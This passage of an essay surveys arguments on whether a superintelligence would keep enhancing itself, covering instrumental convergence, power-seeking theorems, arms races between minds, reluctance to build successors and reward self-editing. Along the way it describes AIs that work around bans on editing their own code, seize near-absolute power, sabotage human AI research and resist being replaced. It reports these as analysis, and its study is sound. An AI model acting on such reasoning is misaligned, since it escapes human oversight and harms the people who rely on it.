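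His best example is practical knowledge spread among many workers. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss could write down how the company does it, because each employee knows different tricks and may not even notice using them. He suggests that American rare-earth refiners, which lag behind Chinese ones, could use cameras and sensors to record everything their workers do. An AI no cleverer than a person could then combine the recordings, suggest many small changes and build on those that succeed.

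In Kording and Marinescu's equation, more copies and faster copies count as more intelligence, so they run into the same ceiling if physical capacity stays fixed. Better refining methods get more out of each machine, which has the same effect as adding machines. If they doubled the output of every refinery and factory, the ceiling would double too. Kording and Marinescu would answer that such gains run out once every machine works at its physical limit. Smith doesn't estimate how far today's machines are from that limit, and he doesn't expect output to explode either. But his example shows that intelligence can raise the ceiling before anyone builds a new machine.

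### Building more machines

Kording and Marinescu treat physical capacity as nearly fixed because it grows so much more slowly than AI. Capital used in the US economy grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

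Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical capacity grows slowly mainly because nobody can manufacture workers. Building factories that nobody could staff makes little sense today, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If AI could do all the mental work people do, it could also operate robots, and factories could then produce their own workforce. Robots wouldn't have to keep getting cheaper as fast as AI does, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

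Binder calculated that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. He based this on US government tables from that year, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With construction delays, doubling would still take less than two years. If people consumed half the output, it would take 20 months.

These figures describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total output to take several years to double if growth starts from today's factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a gradual start too, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots, although AI could design them and direct the work. Binder's estimate also assumes that AI can run every kind of machine it needs, though he thinks a few exceptions would do little harm. If one task in twenty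 still needed people, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

Growth this fast could not last long on one planet. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people use today, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of it after about 13 years. But by then output could be thousands of times larger. Physical capacity has a limit, but a mind that can build machines could achieve far more than today's capacity allows.

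Such a mind has to divide its resources between machines and self-enhancement. In the equal-weights example, if its intelligence is already 100P, doubling it raises output from 1.98P to 1.99P, while doubling its physical capacity raises output to 3.92P. Its best next step is to build machines, unless doubling its physical capacity takes vastly more resources than doubling its intelligence.

Reducing the resources needed for intelligence changes this less than one might expect. If a unit of intelligence takes only a hundredth of the resources that a unit of physical capacity does, the mind gets the most output by having ten times as much intelligence as physical capacity, but it still spends only about 9 percent of its resources on intelligence and the rest on physical capacity.

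A mind that follows this rule only postpones improving its intelligence. Once its physical capacity has doubled, doubling its intelligence becomes worthwhile again, and the two together double its output. If the ratio between the resources needed to expand each stays the same, its intelligence should grow as fast as its machinery. An observer who saw it spend ten years building power stations instead of improving itself might wrongly conclude that it had levelled off for good.

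A mind trying to improve itself can also run short of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could hold back AI's work on better AI, including data, computers for training and experiments, and human researchers if AI lacks their judgement about what to try. Each is a limit only if the others can't easily replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested whether computing power is such a limit, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its main estimate, research effort could readily replace computing power, so a mind might keep improving its own methods on the hardware it has. But four companies are a small sample, and the result could change if progress depends on experiments on the scale of the most advanced AI systems. In that case, a mind would have to build chip factories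 before it could become much more intelligent.

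## Self-enhancement as a means to other goals

The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to keep improving itself is that more intelligence, like more power stations and chips, would help it achieve its other goals. People can make this argument without knowing what the superintelligence wants, because it applies whether the goal is oak forests or digits of pi.

### The argument from almost any goal

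Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that systems which pursue goals will tend to study how they work and then improve themselves. For example, a chess program that could edit its own code would have a reason to make its search more efficient, because it would then win more games. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

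He thought that counteracting them would be hard. In a talk about the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he imagines a system that feels sick whenever it thinks of changing its own code. Because improving itself would still serve its other goals, the system would look for ways around the nausea. It might build a second machine to do the thinking it can't do itself, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and change only that layer. The example assumes that the system is averse only to changing its own code. A system equally averse to these workarounds would have no reason to use them.

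Bostrom gave the argument a more general form, which runs roughly like this:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. Better reasoning is one of them, because it tends to improve decisions.
4. An intelligent agent is likely to notice this.
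5. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably try to enhance themselves, whatever else they want.

Given the first step, we can't assume that a superintelligence would become content as it became wiser. The other steps apply Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" to intelligence. He also applies it to survival, technology, resources and an agent's preservation of its current goals.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, even though they feel no urge to file. A mind could likewise improve itself without craving intelligence, and it would then lose interest as soon as improvement stopped helping with its other goals.

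### Bostrom's exceptions

People who repeat this argument often leave out Bostrom's qualifications. He sees no general reason for an agent to seek kinds of enhancement that are useless to it. For example, contradictory beliefs can lose money for an agent that bets. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain, a bookmaker could sell it two bets for $60 each, one paying $100 if it rains and the other paying $100 if it doesn't, and it would lose $20 whatever the weather. But an agent that never bets loses little by having such beliefs, and it saves the effort of finding and fixing every contradiction.

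An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own either. This exception matters least for a superintelligence, since its own judgment would be better than any adviser's. It could still build a specialised program, for example to design proteins, and leave its own mind unchanged.

Intelligence may also take more effort to maintain than it is worth. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which no longer needs all of its brain once it settles on a rock, because it has too little information left to process. The animal goes further than levelling off. It gives up intelligence it already has, and can do without it because it has hardly any decisions left to make. A superintelligence might reach the same position if it had finished everything it wanted to do, but understanding its world would not be enough.

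An agent may also want to stay ignorant of certain facts, or find that other agents treat it better if it is less clever. For instance, it might accept a limit on its computing power so that others would trust it enough to trade with it.

Bostrom expects a rational agent to place a very high value on enhancement in the special case where its final goals are "fairly unbounded", so that there is nearly always more to achieve, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it enough of a lead to shape the future of life from Earth as it liked.

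The second condition applies to a mind that is still becoming superintelligent. Once a superintelligence has won this contest, it no longer has its strongest reason for self-enhancement. It still has unbounded goals, though, and Bostrom expects it to keep gathering resources to pursue them. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use matter from other stars to build defences for the planet and computers to work out better ways to run it.

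Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop this expansion. Suppose a mind values resources half as much for every century of delay. In a thousand years, it could launch a space probe that uses up one unit of resources and brings in ten units a century later. The thousand-year wait divides the value of both the resources used and the resources gained by 1,024, so their ratio stays the same. The extra century halves the value of the ten units to five, so the probe still brings in five times the value of what it uses up.

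### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom's machine that wants only 32 paperclips shows how far this reasoning can go. Suppose the machine assigns a value of 1 to having exactly 32 good paperclips and 0 to anything else. After making them, it thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has made a mistake. Each check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting a mistake that earlier checks missed.

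| Check | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Gain from the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 2nd | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 |
| 3rd | 1 in a million | 0.000009 |
| 10th | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0000000000009 |

The returns from checking diminish very steeply. All the checks the machine could ever make are worth only 0.001 in total, and the first provides 90 percent of that. But every check is worth something, so if checking uses no resources, the machine always does slightly better by checking again.

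The machine will eventually stop checking if each check uses up anything it values, however slightly. If it values what each check uses at a millionth, it stops after three checks, because the fourth would gain it only 0.0000009. If it values this at a trillionth, it stops after nine. Reducing the value used per check by a factor of a million therefore adds only six checks.

A competing goal has the same effect. Suppose the machine also values oak trees, but so little that the trees it could plant with the resources for one check are worth a billionth as much to it as the paperclips. After six checks, planting trees is a better use of those resources than another check, and if the machine never runs out of places to plant, it never checks the paperclips again.

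The example is better evidence that a modest goal can use up unlimited resources than that it requires unlimited intelligence. Counting to 32 doesn't require superintelligence, so a machine that endlessly checks its count of paperclips mainly needs more counting equipment. More intelligence might still help it invent a different kind of check, which would find mistakes that all the earlier ones share, such as a wrong idea of what counts as a paperclip.

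### From useful to pursued, and from pursued to endless

Money would help most people achieve their goals, but they pursue it only up to a point. Few rob banks, because people also value fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate claims that Bostrom's thesis joins together. The first is that something would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue it. Arguments about catastrophe need a third claim, that agents will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

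Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Applied to this question, the third claim is that a mind will pursue intelligence without end. Thorstad's objection still holds, because a mind with several goals will at some point prefer to spend its resources on another goal. But the bank robbery example makes enhancement look harder to justify than it is, because robbing a bank harms people, and a mind might make its own code more efficient without harming anyone. Scruples would restrain it only when it needed resources that belonged to others.

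In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow questions the second claim as well. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Likewise, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to enhance itself first, because that would delay the milk.

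Some people reply that enhancement would take a superintelligence very little effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about what the agent wants. This is partly right, because whether an hour's delay matters depends on the mind's goals. But how much time and energy an upgrade takes also depends on engineering. A mind that could upgrade itself in a microsecond would have much less reason to put off the upgrade until after fetching the milk.

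### A mind with random desires

Gallow then tests what we could predict about a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives every way the world might turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it, drawing each number independently and in the same way. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value. In a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are.

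With three or more options, some become likelier than others. Suppose her desires for the different worlds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value she expects from an option then has a standard deviation of

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds that the option might lead to. An option with one certain result gets a standard deviation of 1, while an even gamble among four results gets only 1/2, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of the lot, and also more likely to be the worst. Since Sia picks the best, she leans towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow thinks this may count slightly against enhancement, because she can't know what she will choose once she thinks better than she does now.

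When Sia makes a series of decisions, she also leans towards options that lead to more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, she takes the first only if she wants it more than the other nine, so she has a one in ten chance of taking it. Gallow warns against reading this as a wish to survive, because a random Sia would probably play Russian roulette if playing led to further choices and the safe option led to none.

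He finds no general bias towards self-enhancement, but the leaning towards more choices would favour it in some cases. Suppose Sia can make only one thing now, but could choose among ten others after an upgrade. If the thing she wants most is equally likely to be any of the eleven, there is a ten in eleven chance that she prefers the upgrade. Whether real upgrades are like this depends on whether she can foresee what they would let her do.

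Gallow's method also treats Sia's desires about different worlds as unrelated, even when the worlds are nearly identical. She might love a world where she calculates a trillion digits of pi with her present mind and hate one where she calculates the same digits with a better mind. This fairly represents complete ignorance of what she wants. But if we know that a mind wants digits of pi and doesn't care how it gets them, we can predict that it will want faster methods, and Gallow's even odds no longer apply.

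### Counting the places a mind could go

Others have tried to support instrumental convergence with theorems. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between a limited number of states and collect a reward in each. They shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one option leads to all the same states as another, or to an equivalent set, plus some more, it is the best choice in at least as many shuffles. Being switched off leads to just one state, so in most shuffles the agent does better by staying on.

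Thorstad replies by adding a place he calls Dreamland to their model. It contains many connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. Contentedly giving up self-enhancement could also be a Dreamland, with countless different things to contemplate. Anyone who doubts that most superintelligences would choose this has to accept that the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what a mind will do.

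Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling itself. Upbringing and moral understanding make a person unlikely to prefer robbing an old woman to helping her across the street, so someone who would rather help her has not just been lucky in a random draw of preferences. Adding blackmail and murder to the options wouldn't make crime any more tempting. Thorstad thinks an AI's goals will likewise depend on its training and its capacity to learn about morality. So to know whether a mind will seek ever more intelligence, we should look at how it got its goals.

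*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Enhancement could then promote nearly every goal even if it barely raised the chance of achieving each one.

### What survives the criticism

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney also starts with random goals, but the agent cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it can bring about everything it could in the other, including every mixture of probabilities, and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose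 the more powerful situation. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful situation.

This covers free self-improvements that let a mind learn more from evidence it already has. As in Good's proof about free information, the improved mind could always follow its old plan.

Gallow had objected that results like this are too easy to be interesting. Free abilities are never a drawback, and neither are free birthday candles. Tarsney grants that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, but points out that the results also say something about choices that aren't free. If a mind expects to do better after an upgrade, it will accept some risk to get it. Say it measures success from 0 to 1, and a failed upgrade would leave it with 0. The greatest risk of failure worth accepting is then

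1 − (expected success now) / (expected success after the upgrade)

| Expected success now | After a successful upgrade | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9% |

Each upgrade in the table removes at least four-fifths of the mind's remaining failures, yet the risk the mind should accept falls by a factor of about fifty from one end of the table to the other. A mind that already achieves nearly everything it wants should be very cautious about changing itself, particularly if a failed upgrade could alter its goals.

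Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals prefers. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One upgrade lets a mind rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 percent chance, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. A mind that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to succeed with the first upgrade and succeeds 92 percent of the time with the second. A mind that wants only one of the ten outcomes succeeds 11 percent of the time with the first and 25 percent with the second. Without knowing a mind's goals, we can't say which upgrade it would choose.

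Tarsney thinks predictions become firmer when a mind has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A mind with nearly any goal would then do best to seize the chance, unless it already expected to do very well without that power or would lose a lot by trying. But this reasoning applies to a mind that doesn't have such power yet. Tarsney's model contains a finite number of outcomes, so one of them must be best, and a mind that can already bring it about with near certainty has almost nothing left to gain. A mind that wants as many digits of pi as possible doesn't fit the model, because there is always a better outcome with more digits.

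### A contest for one prize

Rivals can make a mind want more intelligence even when its own projects don't need it. Suppose two minds compete for a prize worth V, such as a star that only one of them can use. One spends x on improving itself and the other spends y, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first mind can expect a profit of

V × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the first mind's expected winnings by V × y/(x + y)², so it should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. The same reasoning for the second mind gives V × x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x and y are equal, in which case each is V/4.

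For a prize worth 100, each side therefore spends 25. The table shows why neither would change its spending while the other spends 25.

| Own spending | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 29% | 18.6 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 40 | 62% | 21.5 |
| 100 | 80% | −20 |

Together the two minds spend half the value of the prize, but their chances of winning are the same as if each had spent 1. Either would gain by enhancing itself if the other did not, but neither gains an edge when both do. The waste grows with more rivals. Ten equal competitors spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each can expect a profit of only 1.

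If both sides agreed to spend 1, each could expect a profit of 49 instead of 25. But if one kept the agreement, the other could raise its spending to 9, win 90 percent of the time and expect a profit of 81. The agreement therefore needs some way to detect or prevent cheating. Bostrom suggests that artificial minds might manage this better than people. A mind able to rewrite its own goals could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect the result.

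If a new prize comes up every year, and last year's improvements give neither side an edge because both have them, each mind spends another 25 on improvement each time. Both keep becoming more intelligent while the odds stay even. This happens even if neither values intelligence for its own sake or has any other use for it.

Such a mind also can't finish understanding its environment, because its rival is part of that environment and keeps changing. But rivalry depends on conflicting aims. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would all give way if one of them asked for something else. Each has complete power over the pizza, and none has a reason to compete for it.

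### One mind or many

A lone superintelligence would win every such contest using almost no resources. Bostrom notes that it would lose some reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, and might avoid inventions that could threaten its own stability. But he doesn't think a mind with no competitors would be content with modest resources. People seek much of their wealth for status, which a lone mind wouldn't need, but it could still use more matter and energy to run faster, run longer or create new civilisations. It might also build defences in case it turned out not to be alone.

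In a society of superintelligences, competition makes the outcome depend less on what most of them initially want. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes a population of artificial minds that compete for computing power. Those that want more tend to get more and spread, while others die out, until most survivors are minds that compete for resources. Hutter expects them to fight only when it serves their interests, much as economic competition has replaced many wars between countries.

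Gallow's even odds matter much less in a society of minds. Suppose only one mind in a thousand wants to expand, and it and its copies double in number every year while the others stay as they are. After ten years, the expanding minds make up just over half the population, and after twenty years they make up 99.9 percent. The argument about a lone mind depends on that mind wanting growth, but a society can grow even if only a few members want to, provided that they have room and nobody stops them.

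But competition doesn't always reward intelligence. Hutter points out that bacteria survive and multiply very well without much of it, and natural selection produced the sea squirt's habit of digesting its brain. If a simpler mind could hold its territory with less energy, it might outlast a cleverer one. Competing minds will keep enhancing themselves only as long as this helps them win more than spending the same resources on something else, such as stronger defenses.

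Hutter also considers a world with a single mind, or a society so tightly regulated that it acts like one. He thinks this world could be more peaceful, though controlling individuals might severely limit their freedom and creativity. It could end the race by deciding how much intelligence it needed, but Hutter thinks a society of separate, interacting minds is more likely.

### When a ceiling ends the race

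A limit on ability can end the race and leave both sides better off. If spending beyond 10 couldn't improve either mind any further in the earlier contest for a prize worth 100, both would spend 10 and stop. Each would still win half the time, but its expected profit would be 40 instead of 25. A limit above 25 would make no difference, because both minds would stop before reaching it.

This works only if the minds can reach the ceiling, or if small differences near it hardly matter. Suppose two minds score 0.99 and 0.999 on a scale that ends at 1. If each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined scores, the better mind wins 50.2 percent of the time and has little reason to improve. But the chances may instead be proportional to how long each mind goes between mistakes. The better mind goes ten times as long, so it would win about 91 percent of the time. Both minds would then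 have a strong reason to keep improving, however close to 1 they got. Hutter compares this to sports in which a split second decides who wins the whole prize.

Two minds at the limit of intelligence could still compete on speed, so the loser of a close contest might build more computers instead of trying to think better. Hutter expects computers to stop improving when they reach the best design physics allows, and expansion to stop when the minds have used all the matter they can reach.

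## Why a mind might decline to change itself

A mind that could improve itself, and would do better if it did, might still choose not to. In 2010, Chalmers distinguished two kinds of defeater, situational and motivational, and thought the motivational kind was more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. For example, a system might be intelligent enough to realise that creating a successor was against its interests. He added that one exception could be enough to set off an explosion. If the first AI to surpass humans badly wanted to build better ones, there might be nothing to stop it, whereas other AIs might stop a later one.

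### The danger of a successor with other goals

Salib, a law professor who first posted his argument in May 2023, explains why creating a successor might be against a system's interests. People who fear superintelligence usually rely on three premises, and Salib applies them to an AI that is considering whether to improve itself:

1. Any level of ability can go with any goal, so an improved version may not want what the original wants.
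2. Survival and resources help with almost any goal, so the improved version has a reason to take the original's resources and to stop the original from interfering.
3. Alignment, which means making sure that a more capable mind has the goals its maker intended, is hard.

In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the computers that the first one runs on, and destroys the first AI when it tries to intervene.

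Giving the successor a copy of the first AI's goal fails as a remedy if that goal refers to the AI itself. For example, if an AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as it can, a successor with a copy of that goal would try to make the paper clips itself, and the two would be rivals. Salib expects most AIs to have goals like this, because an AI learns little from rewards for what others do.

An AI may also have learned to want something other than what its training rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where each chest needed one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to pick up every key. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

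In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would still consider it a failure. To pass on its own goal, the first AI would have to find it among the billions of numbers that make up its neural network, which nobody yet knows how to do. Salib notes that this difficulty comes from current methods and need not affect every possible AI. A mind that kept its goals in readable code could copy them much more easily.

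### Hardware, methods and new minds

Adding hardware is the safest improvement, since a program can run on faster chips without any change to the numbers that hold its goals. Salib accepts that the risk is fairly low, but thinks speed alone might change what a mind wants. An hour's conversation would seem to last six weeks to a mind running a thousand times faster, and a human mind copied into a computer that fast might soon have very different priorities. This is a good reason for caution if experience changes what the mind wants, as it does with people, but a mind with fixed goals would only have to change its plans.

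The mind could also use the hardware to run copies of itself. The copies would start with identical goals but would be rivals if each wanted success for itself. Salib adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that don't match their members' goals. Letting each copy run only long enough to finish one task would reduce both risks.

The risk that a new method will change a mind's goals depends on where the mind stores the method. If it finds a better way to sort names, it can keep that as a separate program and use it as a person uses a calculator. Retraining is riskier because the same parameters may hold both the mind's skills and its goals. The preference for building something new over altering what exists could therefore arise within a single mind, even one that had never built a successor. A backup would help only if something else decided when to restore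 it, since a mind with new goals would not want the old ones back.

Building a new mind from scratch looks riskiest, because the new mind will have only the goals its maker manages to give it. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time. In both cases, a mind may fail because it doesn't fully understand itself or what it wants. The danger of a change therefore depends on how much it disturbs whatever holds the mind's goals, not on matters such as whether the result counts as the same mind. A mind that refused every change that would disturb whatever holds its goals could still gain a great deal from faster chips, more memory and better tools.

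### Whether a more capable mind could solve the problem

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise the danger, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align |
| Improve, align, recognise the danger | Improves itself without a pause |
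| Recognise the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| Recognise the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can improve |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

He thinks the third row is the most likely. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly the human level, at least if AIs had any influence over it. Progress has instead sped up, at least at Anthropic, but people still direct that work, so this doesn't show what AIs would choose for themselves.

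Salib's argument gives much less reason to expect a superintelligence to stop. He expects that if people built a superhuman AI directly, it would probably solve alignment before they did and then create even more capable AIs. The danger would only delay such a mind, though the delay could recur if each new level of ability made the next successor harder to check.

A delay becomes a permanent stop if the mind can never make the risk small enough. Suppose that even after its best checks, every upgrade has a 1 percent chance of changing its goals, in which case it would achieve nothing it now values. Under Tarsney's rule for the greatest acceptable risk, it should accept an upgrade that raises its chance of success from 90 to 99 percent but refuse the next one, from 99 to 99.9 percent, because the gain is too small to justify the risk.

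Even a perfectly aligned successor might replace its maker. Salib thinks the maker might gladly accept this if the successor shared its highest priorities. A mind that valued its own survival as a final goal might not accept being replaced.

### The fear of being overtaken

A mind that would prefer to wait may not feel able to if a rival could go ahead first. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this choice as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. A player that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to each player. The same game can describe two minds deciding whether to improve themselves. If both go ahead, the damage doubles in the first three rows of the table but not in the last, which represents cases such as both failing for the same reason.

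| Expected damage r | If only one improves, it gets | The other gets | If both improve, each gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Both improve and both gain |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | Both improve, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Neither improves |
| 1.5, not doubled | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

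Conitzer compares the last case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one lights candles, the other may as well light some too, because doing so won't change whether the house burns down. He thinks sensible players should be able to agree not to light any.

The game leaves out an important part of the fear of being overtaken. Suppose a mind that stays behind while its rival improves loses a further 1, perhaps because the rival takes its resources. In the third row, it would then get −2.5 by waiting and −2 by improving, so it should improve if its rival does. Both minds still do best if neither improves, but each now has to trust the other not to improve.

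Salib thinks AIs could build this trust more easily than people can. They could show one another their code, if the others can understand it, and an AI could partly predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be only a few AIs able to improve themselves at first, and they might sabotage human research that could make them obsolete or produce a more dangerous AI. But he accepts that cooperation could break down as people built more AIs. Fear of a rival can therefore lead an AI to resume improving itself sooner than it would if it were alone.

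### Rewriting the score

A mind that can rewrite itself could make its goals easier instead of making itself more intelligent. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence designed by people will eventually do this. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three grid. After n moves, the machine's score is

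100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n otherwise

The puzzle in his example takes two moves to solve, so the best possible score is 98. But if the machine can edit its scoring rule, it can make the score infinite however the tiles are arranged. It then has no reason to work on the puzzle or do anything else, so it becomes inert.

Designers could try to lock the scoring rule, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence could, by definition, get past any lock people devise. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a mind can be far better than people at nearly every task and still be unable to break a particular lock, just as no mind can beat the proven limit on sorting names by comparing them in pairs.

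Menezes makes an exception for minds that arise through evolution, whose only underlying measure of success is survival. Those that become inert die out. A designed superintelligence might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its score. Protecting the score better would give it more time to start one, so Menezes concludes that this protection could make the machine more dangerous.

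The main objection to the puzzle example is that the machine must decide whether to edit its scoring rule while it still has the old one. Under the old rule, spending one step on the edit and leaving the tiles out of order scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98, so the machine would solve the puzzle. Menezes gets the opposite answer because he judges the edit by the new rule. A parent would likewise judge by their current values and refuse a pill that brought perfect happiness by removing all love for their children. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds in a formal analysis that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges the future by its current goals.

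A mind whose present goal is a high score, rather than correctly ordered tiles, would still make the edit. But it might not become inert afterwards. If it wanted the score to stay high, it would have to protect its memory from power cuts and from anyone who might change the score back. It would become inert only if the edit also left it with no concern for the future.

A mind could also lose its goals without choosing to. Everitt and colleagues' result assumes an agent that always picks the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that when agents choose imperfectly, self-modification can make their alignment deteriorate exponentially. Incomplete knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. Even if each change has a 99 percent chance of leaving a mind's goals intact, the chance that they survive a hundred changes is 37 percent. A mind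 that knows this has a reason to make few changes to itself.

### When motivation runs out before ability

People already rewrite their scores in a limited way, by satisfying a desire with something that only imitates its real object. In MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the brain engineer Ed Boyden gives drug addiction and compulsive checking of email as examples. He worries that an advanced intelligence could lose its motivation long before reaching the limit of its ability. It might realize that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that building a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games from then on.

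Boyden contrasts an intelligence explosion with a fixed point, which in mathematics is a value that a process leaves unchanged. If we repeatedly halve a number and add 1, 2 stays at 2, and any other starting number approaches 2. A society could similarly settle into a state that keeps reproducing itself, such as one in which everyone watches videos forever. He thinks designers would need "motivation amplification" to avoid this, so that each new mind wanted to build a better one and made sure its successor wanted the same.

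For the series of minds to continue forever, the motivation to build a successor would have to last through every generation. Whether it could depends on how fast the chance of losing it shrinks, as with the harmonic and halving sums. If each new mind has a 10 percent chance of not building the next, the series will produce nine successors on average and is certain to end eventually. The same is true if the chance falls slowly, from 1/10 to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, though the average will be higher. But if the chance halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, there is about an 81 percent chance that the series never ends.

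However, Boyden doesn't explain why thinking about the death of the sun should discourage a mind that doesn't value permanence. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi can still do so for a few billion years. If it foresees that its successor would prefer video games, it has a reason not to build that successor, the same one Salib's AI has for not building a rival. Boyden's worry applies better to minds whose motives, like people's, change as they learn or give way to distractions.

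Boyden also suggests a more intelligent mind might see so many possible actions that it could not choose among them. This is less convincing, because a mind that weighs the value of further thought stops comparing actions once another comparison isn't worth the time.

### Systems that may want nothing

So far, every argument has assumed a mind with lasting goals of its own. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), the engineer and futurist Eric Drexler argues that trained AI systems don't have such goals by default. He reasons that evolution kept only the animals that survived and reproduced, so everything about them, including their intelligence, had to serve those ends. AI developers instead keep whatever settings make a model better at its tasks, and the model's own survival usually isn't one of those tasks. He argues that this produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies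 its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

In Drexler's view, an AI doesn't need to change itself. Animals have to grow, heal and learn for themselves, but people can update an AI from outside. He describes AI that helps develop better AI as a set of tools in a process where people create, change and discard one model after another, with no lasting self that decides whether to improve. He also points out that Bostrom's argument for self-enhancement applies only to systems that act on final goals.

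The title overstates Drexler's position. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, because they have learned from human writing or because designers built or trained them to. In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, which states outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. But he denies that they have, as animals do, a basic drive to survive that organises everything else about them. The philosopher Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?*, and says that AI systems will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

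A system with no drives of its own can still improve AI. Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tested many kinds of changes, with some success. It began only when asked, as Drexler would expect, but then showed none of the reluctance that Salib predicts. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was far less capable than the AI that built it and posed no threat to it.

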